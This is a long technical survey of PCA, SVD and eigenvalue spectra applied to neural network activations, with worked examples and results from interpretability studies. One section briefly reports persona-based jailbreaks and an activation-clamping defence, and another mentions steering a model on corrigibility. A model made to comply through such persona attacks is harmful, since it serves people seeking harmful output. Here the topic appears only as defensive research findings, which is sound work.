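# Eigen-decomposition of Neural Network Activations: Methods, Findings and Limits of Scale

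## Activations as a matrix, and what its eigenvectors mean

Eigen-decomposition of neural network activations is a family of linear-algebra methods for studying what a trained neural network has learned. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its activations (the numbers computed inside it), arranges them in a table, and computes from the table a set of directions, each ranked by a number called its eigenvalue. The oldest of these methods is principal component analysis (PCA). Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, who worked decades before computers made it practical beyond very small datasets.

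### From a network to a table

A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights (the values that training adjusts) and usually applies a nonlinear function to the results, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a unit, or neuron, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. A layer of 512 units turns every input into 512 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space.

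Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token. Most of them are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token by itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a token's list its residual stream. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model stores for that word or word piece. Every attention or MLP layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final stream into a score for each possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.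 Vision transformers can have a residual stream too. They cut a picture into fixed-size patches and treat each patch as a token, as *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, 2026) explains.

The activation matrix X has n rows and d columns, and records the d values at one layer of the network for each of n inputs. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all n inputs. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) define a unit's representation as this column, because nobody could record its response to every possible input. Anything computed from X therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network, and a different set of inputs generally gives different directions.

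Researchers also choose what each row represents. With language models it is often a single token, so a thousand texts of 500 tokens give half a million rows. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged activations over the tokens of each sentence, so its 627 sentences gave 627 rows. Some matrices are much larger. *EigenGame* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) analysed one with about a million rows and 20 million columns.

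### Centring, covariance and eigenvectors

The first step is centring, which means subtracting from every column its own mean. Geometrically this slides the cloud of n points until its average sits at the origin. Call the centred matrix Z. The covariance matrix is then

C = ZᵀZ / n,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. C has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual units, and the entry in row j and column k is the covariance of units j and k: positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, zero if they have no linear relation. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, divides by n, as here, while Jolliffe and Cadima divide by n − 1, the usual correction for a sample. The choice rescales every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the directions alone.

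An eigenvector of C is a vector v that keeps its direction when multiplied by C, so that Cv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Jolliffe and Cadima derive the connection with variance as follows. Projecting every centred row onto a direction v of length one gives n scores, Zv, with variance vᵀCv. The direction with the largest variance maximises vᵀCv subject to vᵀv = 1. Setting the derivative of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) with respect to v to zero gives Cv = λv, and multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that the variance along v equals λ.

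The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, or first principal component. Each later eigenvector, up to the d-th, is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Scores along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is the sum of the diagonal of C, so dividing an eigenvalue by that sum gives the share of variance its direction explains. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because v and −v satisfy the same equation.

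### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and a researcher records their activations for five inputs. The means are 4 and 8.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred | Score on first eigenvector | Score on second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.47 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | −4 | −2 | −4.47 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2.24 |
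| D | 3 | 10 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2.24 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 34 for unit 1 and 16 for unit 2, and the products of the two units' centred values add up to 12. Dividing these sums by five gives a covariance matrix with rows (6.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 10λ + 16 = 0, so they are 8 and 2. The eigenvector for 8 points along (2, 1), because the matrix turns (2, 1) into (16, 8). Scaled to length one, it is (0.89, 0.45). The eigenvector for 2 points along (1, −2), at a right angle to the first.

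The first eigenvector explains 8/10, or 80 percent, of the variance and the second explains 20 percent. Of the original axes, unit 1 has 68 percent and unit 2 has 32 percent. These axes together also account for all of the variance, as any perpendicular pair does in two dimensions, a point Gemp and colleagues stress. But the eigenvectors put as much variance as possible into the first direction and leave the two sets of scores uncorrelated.

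This result depends on both centring and scale. Without centring, the matrix XᵀX / n has a leading eigenvector along roughly (1, 1.84), close to the direction of the mean (4, 8), which accounts for 95 percent of the total. It reflects the cloud's position far more than its spread. If unit 2's values were three times as large, the first eigenvector of C would become (0.29, 0.96) and explain 87 percent of the variance. Statisticians often divide each column by its standard deviation to avoid this dependence on scale, as Jolliffe and Cadima describe. For activations the right scale is not obvious, because changing the weights that follow a unit can often compensate for rescaling it.

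### The same directions from the singular value decomposition

In practice software often skips the covariance matrix and factorises Z directly. The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as

Z = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular and of length one, the columns of V likewise, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The columns of V are the right singular vectors. Substituting the factorisation into the definition of C gives

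C = ZᵀZ / n = VΣUᵀUΣVᵀ / n = V(Σ² / n)Vᵀ,

because UᵀU is the identity. The last expression is an eigen-decomposition of C. The right singular vectors of the centred activation matrix are thus the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is λ = σ²/n. In the example the singular values are √40 ≈ 6.32 and √10 ≈ 3.16, and dividing their squares by five returns 8 and 2.

A matrix sends the unit circle to an ellipse. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) builds the decomposition from the observation that the input directions that land on the ellipse's axes are perpendicular. Z maps a direction v to its list of scores Zv, whose squared length is n times the variance along v, so the direction that Z stretches most is the direction of greatest variance. Keeping only the k largest singular values gives the rank-k matrix closest to Z in squared error. In the example, keeping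 one leaves a squared error of 10 out of a total of 50, which is the missing 20 percent.

### Why directions as well as single units

A simpler approach is to study the columns of X one at a time. De Varda and colleagues cite work that found single units in language models responding to punctuation, grammatical number or a particular programming language. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can occupy many units. Raghu and colleagues saw this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They trained two copies from different random starting weights and looked for directions that both had learned. In a layer of 512 units, projecting the activations onto the best 25 of these directions kept nearly all the accuracy, with no retraining. When they instead kept 100 individual units, chosen for their close match to the top 20 directions,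 accuracy was lower than with those 20 directions. They infer that each direction involves five or more units on average.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) as a direction, and an activation vector as the sum of the directions of all features present, each weighted by its strength. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units, with some interference between them. They call this superposition. They trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each, much as PCA would, and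 dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90 percent of inputs, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Methods in this family that return perpendicular directions cannot recover the pentagon's five features one by one, because two-dimensional data have at most two perpendicular directions. PCA, for example, returns two eigenvectors. If the pentagon is regular and the features are independent and vary equally, the variance is the same in every direction, so the eigenvectors are arbitrary.

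Another reason to look beyond units is that the axes of the residual stream are, in principle, arbitrary. Every layer connects to the stream through matrices. Suppose we replace each stream vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation, and each matrix W that takes input from the stream with WRᵀ. Each layer then receives the same input as before, because WRᵀRx = Wx. If we also rotate the output matrices to match, every coordinate takes new values but the model's behaviour stays the same (setting aside a normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes). The eigenvectors of C rotate with the data, and the eigenvalues don't change. The hidden units inside an MLP are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately and ties the computation to those axes.

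Real models depart somewhat from the principle. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates had extreme values, whereas we would expect such values to be spread evenly if the axes were arbitrary. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream. So a transformer does not need its particular axes, and the most likely source of the effect is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

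De Varda and colleagues measured how much the axes matter across 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model with the most correlated unit in another, using some of their sentences, and tested the matches on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the models' own axes in every case. These results suggest that single units are worth examining, but that most of what the models share does not lie along the axes of single units.

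### Four questions about directions

Large variance is only one reason to single out a direction, and Shlens warns that treating it as a sign of importance is a strong and sometimes wrong assumption. The choice of decomposition depends on what researchers want to find. PCA finds the directions that vary most across the inputs. To distinguish one set of data from another, such as true statements from false ones, researchers look for a direction whose variance is large by one measure and small by another, which leads to the generalised eigenproblem Av = λBv. To find what two networks share when their individual units have no natural counterparts, they use canonical correlation analysis, which looks for pairs of directions, one in each network, whose scores rise and fall together. To find directions that affect the output, some methods weight each direction by its effect on the output, because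 a direction may vary a great deal even if later layers don't use it.

### Activations and weights

A separate line of research decomposes the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information and weights as transforming it. A weight matrix W also has an SVD, but its singular vectors mean something different from the eigenvectors of an activation covariance matrix. The leading right singular vector of W is the input direction that W amplifies most. It can be computed without any data, and real inputs may not vary along it. The leading eigenvector of an activation covariance matrix is the direction along which the recorded activations varied most. If the inputs to W have covariance C, the outputs have covariance WCWᵀ, so a direction that W amplifies tenfold adds nothing to the output variance if the inputs are constant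 along it.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into sums of pieces that each pair one input direction with one output direction. They liken this to an SVD with more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and they select the pieces by how the model's output changes when some are removed. They work on weights partly because methods based on activations have revealed a good deal about what networks represent but much less about how the parameters compute it. Cao and colleagues argue that studying weights alone is also insufficient, because a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and the weights do not determine which pieces matter on real inputs. Their method learns decompositions of the activations and weights together, using the activations to constrain the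 choice of weight pieces. They applied it to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters.

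## Principal components of activations and what they show

PCA needs no labels and only a few lines of code, so researchers often run it first on a new set of activations. It is harder to choose which activations to analyse and to work out what the components mean.

### The procedure

Researchers choose the texts and tokens to suit their question. A study of weekdays, for example, might record the residual stream at the token "Monday". The layer matters too, because early and middle layers tend to contain information about the text's subject, while the last layers increasingly contain information about the model's next prediction. Besides centring the vectors, some researchers scale each one to length one so that a few extreme activations cannot dominate the first component.

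The simplest way to interpret a component, which is a list of d numbers, is to read the inputs with extreme scores on it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Directions to Regions* for directions from a method related to PCA. They collected the 12 contexts with the highest scores and the 12 with the lowest, and labelled the two ends separately because the sign is arbitrary. Human and machine annotators rarely chose "no pattern". Perhaps nearly every direction has a meaning, but people and language models are also good at finding a theme in any dozen texts.

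A stronger check compares the scores with a known variable, for example by computing how much of their variance is explained by the hour of the day. Even a perfect match does not show that the model uses the component. To test that, researchers change an activation h along a unit-length component v and run the remaining layers. Steering adds a multiple of v to h. Ablation removes the component by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Patching replaces h with h + ((h′ − h)·v)v, which swaps in the score of h′, an activation from another input. If the output changes as expected, and changes less when a random direction is used instead, later layers probably use the component.

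### Tokens, averages and differences

Suppose the rows of X fall into groups, such as one group per weekday. The covariance matrix then splits exactly into two parts:

C = C_within + C_between.

C_within describes how rows scatter around their own group's average, and C_between describes how the group averages differ. PCA on raw token activations decomposes the sum of the two, so the leading components can reflect any mix of topic, grammar and word identity. PCA on group averages decomposes C_between alone. This isolates the variable that defines the groups, but g groups yield at most g − 1 components (six for seven weekdays), and the result doesn't show how widely individual tokens scatter.

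A third kind of table holds differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as the same question with a desired and an undesired answer. Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, but centring also removes the average difference, which is often what the researcher wants to find. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) consider an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector v\*. Every row of the difference table is then v\*, so centring turns the table into zeros and leaves no first component. Without centring, the matrix to decompose would be v\*v\*ᵀ, whose leading eigenvector points along v\*.

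Pooling the positive and negative activations does not reliably make the difference between them the first principal component. If the two groups are equally large and their means differ by δ, this difference adds C_between = δδᵀ/4 to the pooled covariance. Suppose both groups have variance 9 in some direction perpendicular to δ and none along δ. The pooled variance along δ is then |δ|²/4, so δ gives the first component only if it is longer than 6. If it is shorter, it gives the second component, even though it separates the groups perfectly.

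### A curve that counts characters

Emails and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model needs a count of the characters so far in the current line, but its input is tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a body of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens at that count, then ran PCA on the 150 averages.

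Six components account for 95 percent of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a helix-like curve with neighbouring counts side by side, and the next three add a more complicated twist. The representation is therefore richer than a single direction along which the score grows, even though a linear regression on the stream predicts the count with an R² of 0.985.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable at similar vector lengths. It also lets an attention head rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so their dot product is large when the line is almost full. With a single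 direction per quantity, a linear map could only rescale the two numbers, and their product would have no natural threshold.

The interventions support this account. Removing the subspace of the leading components strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the last line of the prompt had 42 characters. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count at the last two tokens in three early layers. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

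Near the end of the model, PCA on average activations shows that the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above another token 91 percent of the time. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that in a small transformer that learned to break lines at one fixed width, the curve emerged together with accurate predictions, and removing its subspace early in training had no effect.

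### An axis of personas

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main ways these characters differ in the activations of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 responses per role by combining five instructions with 240 questions. A language model judged whether each response expressed the role. For the responses that passed, they averaged the middle layer's residual stream over all response tokens to get a vector for each role. They averaged responses that fully adopted the role separately from those in which the model still called itself an AI, so a role could have two vectors. They then ran PCA on 377 to 463 centred vectors, depending on the model.

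Between 4 and 19 components explain 70 percent of the variance among these vectors. The first has bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default persona lies almost at the end of this component, but well inside the range on the next nine. The ordering of roles on the first component correlates above 0.92 between every pair of models, but agreement falls quickly on later components. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and both are nearly unrelated to Gemma.

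These components describe differences between averages. Individual responses vary in many other ways, and the components account for only 19 to 34 percent of the activation variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. The components also depend on which roles are chosen. Giving some roles a second vector, taken from responses in which the model still called itself an AI, may strengthen an axis of this kind. But when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the first component again separated traits expected of an assistant, such as calm and methodical, from traits such as flippant and bitter.

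For most of their experiments, they replaced the first component with a difference of means, the average default activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. This difference has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model, and it worked equally well in interventions. They recommend it because the first component of another model may not be the same axis.

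To keep a model near its default persona, they raised its score on the axis whenever it fell below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The formula raises the score h·v to τ if it is below τ and otherwise changes nothing, because the minimum is then zero. Applying it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply) by nearly 60 percent, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. PCA was useful here mainly because it helped the researchers find a contrast that they could then define directly.

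### Weekdays on a circle

The most interesting structure sometimes lies in components after the first. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the results. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order, and those from another did the same for the months. The circle usually lay in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape resembles a cone.

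Engels and colleagues then tested whether models compute with the circle by asking questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a circle within the top five components at the day's token, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, perhaps because the rest still carried information about the original day.

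They also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences combining 22 clock times with the seven days. On the first component, 99 percent of the variance was between hours. The weekdays were separated in the plane of the second and third components, where 96 percent of the variance was between days. Clock times moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that don't refer to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far.

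Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step along the part of the early–late difference outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring, which means that the researcher adds the smooth curve drawn through those seven points in a PCA plot.

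Their test on web text shows how much variation a table of averages can leave out. Across nearly 33,000 excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not far below the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they substituted each of the other six days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the original scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifts the activations for all seven days together.

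### Components against means and sparse autoencoders

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such directions on 500 concepts in the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection test measures how well scores along a direction separate new texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, they added the direction during generation, and a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which penalises failure on any one of them.

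| Method | How it finds the direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, chosen with labels | Picks the feature that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | PCA on differences between random pairs, each scaled to length one | 0.712 | 0.127 |
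| SAE, chosen by description | Uses the feature with the matching automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | First component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | No direction; instructs the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA scored lower than the difference of means because it finds the directions of greatest variance, which need not separate texts with the concept from texts without it. It was also given only texts that contained the concept, so the contrast with other texts never entered the calculation. It still beat chance, probably because some tokens in those texts express the concept more than others. Including the texts without the concept made no significant difference, as we would expect if the concept's shift is small compared with other variation. Using differences between random pairs does not solve this problem, because the difference of two independent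 draws from a distribution with covariance C has covariance 2C, which has the same eigenvectors. Scaling each difference to length one does change the result, and may explain the slightly better scores.

PCA's disadvantage stands out less in steering, where every method that adds a direction computed in one of these ways performed far worse than prompting. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA, so a direction that separates texts well does not necessarily change the output well.

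Im and Li reached a similar ranking with paired prompts for seven behaviours in a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference gave higher accuracy for all seven behaviours, ranging from 62 to 90 percent, against 32 to 68 percent for the first component of the differences. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the accuracies were 90 and 68 percent, and plots showed the positive and negative examples separating in a direction almost perpendicular to the first component. Im and Li also prove that the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The proof covers only activations, so the experiments are still needed to show that behaviour follows.

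The result for SAEs has since changed more than the result for PCA. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that AxBench's automatic descriptions often mislabelled features. They instead labelled features of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by matching them to the tags people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features selected this way steered nearly as well as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but less well than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and layer, so the result shows that some features steer well but not that a typical one does. This method is harder to apply to PCA because PCA returns at most d components, while an SAE offers many thousands of candidates.

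Shafran and colleagues found that averages can steer models well even without labels. They divided activation space into regions and moved activations towards a region's average. In most settings this worked better than steering with SAE features, typically by a factor of about two.

### Rotated components, waves and changing texts

Even when variance is the right criterion, individual components may not correspond to anything in the model. Suppose a layer represents two independent features of equal variance along directions 60 degrees apart. The first component lies between them, 30 degrees from each, and explains 75 percent of the variance. The two components together span the correct plane, but neither aligns with a feature. More data will not fix this, because PCA requires its components to be orthogonal.

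Components with similar eigenvalues are also unstable. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have variances 1.05 and 1, and a finite sample gives them a spurious covariance of 0.05. The estimated components then rotate by about 32 degrees. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same error would rotate them by only 3 degrees. The difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, called the eigengap, therefore limits how much can be read into a single component, and mathematicians have derived bounds on the error in terms of it. A perfect circle, like the regular pentagon of features, has a well-defined plane, but the axes within that plane are arbitrary. Such rotation could also explain some of the differences between models in later persona components.

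Wave-shaped components need particularly careful interpretation because PCA can produce "phantom oscillations" from noise, from smooth change over time or space, or from small shifts between observations, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance. This is easiest to see when the rows of the data have positions on a ring and the similarity of two rows depends only on their distance. Each row of the similarity matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues.

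Random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, give a similar result. For many long, independent walks, the k-th component explains a share of the variance close to 6/(π²k²), or 61, 15 and 7 percent for the first three, and follows a cosine over time even though none of the walks oscillates. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) gives an example with 100 unrelated series of 100 observations, half of them random walks and half pure noise. The first three components appear to explain 38 percent of the variance, although the series have no common cause. Activations can show the same effect whenever their rows have a natural order, such as position in a text or step of training.

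Gurnee and colleagues show that projecting ordered vectors into fewer dimensions can by itself produce ripples like those in the character-counting curve. They started with 150 vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and projected them onto the top five eigenvectors. The projected curve rippled, and the similarity between vectors alternated between positive and negative as the distance between them grew. They found the same alternation in similarities between the model's average activations and between the weights of classifiers trained to read the count, which suggests that the model also packs the counts into few dimensions. Their interventions show that the subspace affects line breaks, but they don't show that each ripple has its own function.

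A pattern is better evidence of learned structure if smoothness alone would not produce it. *From Neurons to Neutrons* examined a network trained on nuclear physics data and found that the first two principal components separated even from odd numbers of protons. This pattern alternates with every added proton, which is as fast as possible, whereas the phantom oscillations produced by smooth data put the slowest waves in the first components.

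Components computed from one set of texts may not suit another. In an informal experiment on Llama 3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, a researcher stacked the stream vectors from all layers and tokens of a single text and computed their SVD. The researcher then ran the model with the stream projected onto the top n directions, and searched for the smallest n at which the model gave the text at least its original probability. For one passage about the meaning of life, this n was 1,886.

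If such subspaces contained a common core for English plus some directions for each topic, two of them should overlap more than chance predicts. Random subspaces of n₁ and n₂ dimensions have an expected overlap of n₁n₂/4096, and the overlaps among four texts matched this figure to within about 1 percent. Across about 1,200 model-generated texts, even the least used direction belonged to about half of the subspaces. So the test found different subspaces for different texts, but no directions reserved for particular topics. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the generated texts were mathematical and the method counted each direction as either used or unused. Low-variance directions are also hard to estimate from a single text, which would make any overlap look more random.

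Shafran and colleagues address this dependence by fitting separate directions to each part of activation space. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, learns up to 32,000 regions, each with its own average and ten directions of variation. They trained it on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and from Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a single word in varied contexts, and their directions mostly tracked grammar and form. Others covered a broad theme, such as films, and their directions more often separated meanings, such as film genres. The directions within a region can still be rotated without changing the fit, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace they span rather than each direction separately.

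## Eigenvalue spectra as measures of how many dimensions a model uses

Researchers can use the spectrum, which lists the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, to measure how many directions the variance spreads over without interpreting each principal component. Eigenvalues are often easier to estimate than eigenvectors. In the earlier example of two directions with variances 1.05 and 1, a spurious covariance of 0.05 rotates the components by about 32 degrees but changes each eigenvalue by only about 0.03.

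### Three summaries of a spectrum

Almost every eigenvalue of a real activation covariance matrix is above zero, so a count of the nonzero ones tells us little. Researchers prefer formulas in which small eigenvalues count for less. The two most common start from the share of variance along each eigenvector, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ²,

and the entropy-based effective rank is

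ER = exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ).

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) call the second number RankMe in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas give k.

The participation ratio and the effective rank disagree when the eigenvalues are unequal. For eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. The shares of variance are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.64, so the effective rank is e^0.64, or about 1.9. The participation ratio is lower because it squares the shares, which reduces the weight of small directions. The two small directions hold 20 percent of the variance and contribute 0.46 of the 0.64 in the entropy, but only 0.02 of the 0.66 in the sum of squares.

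A long tail of small eigenvalues makes the gap between the participation ratio and the effective rank much larger. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and m others share the rest equally. The participation ratio stays below 4 however large m is, while the effective rank is 2√m, which is 20 for m = 100 and 200 for m = 10,000.

The third summary describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. On a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank, activation spectra often lie close to a straight line over a wide range. The k-th eigenvalue is then roughly proportional to k^−α, where the power-law exponent α is the steepness of the line. With α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) calculates how exact power laws would distribute variance over 768 directions. The table gives its percentages,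 along with the participation ratio and effective rank of the same spectra.

| Exponent α | Variance in the first direction | Variance in the first 10% of directions | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 68.2% | 32 | 152 |
| 1.5 | 39.4% | 93.9% | 5.4 | 18 |
| 2.0 | 60.8% | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |

Reported exponents are about 1.1 to 1.3 for models built like LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. At α = 1, the same layer uses 32 dimensions by one formula and 152 by the other, so a dimension count means little without the formula used to calculate it.

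### What the eigenvalues leave out

A spectrum describes only how variance is distributed across directions. Rotating the activations does not change the spectrum, so a network whose leading direction tracks grammar can have the same spectrum as one whose leading direction tracks text length.

Effective rank also does not measure the number of features. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that stored five features in two dimensions, where no measure of rank can exceed two. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the average activations for a single variable, the number of characters in a line, spread over six components.

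The spectrum also can't show whether the model uses a direction. Testing that requires interventions like those in the last section. Entropy and effective rank can change for reasons that have little to do with most of the data. A few tokens with extreme activations can sharply lower the entropy of a middle layer, and a small sample biases effective rank downwards.

### Three phases of pretraining

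During pretraining, a language model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls almost steadily, but Li and colleagues found that the spectrum follows a different pattern. They used public checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. For each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens, recorded the last layer's activation at the last token, and computed the covariance matrix of these activations across the texts. They chose this activation because the model computes its next-token prediction directly from it.

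In the first phase, while the learning rate is still rising, the activations collapse onto a few directions. Early checkpoints from this phase produce repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt. In the second, which Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold and the power-law exponent falls. In the third, the compression-seeking phase, variance concentrates again along the leading eigenvectors. They saw this sequence in both model families and at intermediate layers, although the activations of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 expanded and contracted again later. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, saw a similar sequence in small-batch runs, but treat it as secondary evidence because how clearly it appears depends heavily on how they align the measurements.

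To find out what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a simple lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89 percent of these runs were at most five tokens long, so agreement with the lookup model mainly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement peaked late in the expansion phase and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

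They conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression. The claim about short-range statistics is better supported. TriviaQA also tests recall of facts, which could improve for reasons unrelated to long contexts.

Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89) and with the exponent (0.54 to 0.84), so accuracy tended to be higher when activations were more concentrated. But accuracy rises through most of training, and any other quantity that mostly rises or falls over the same period will correlate with it. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

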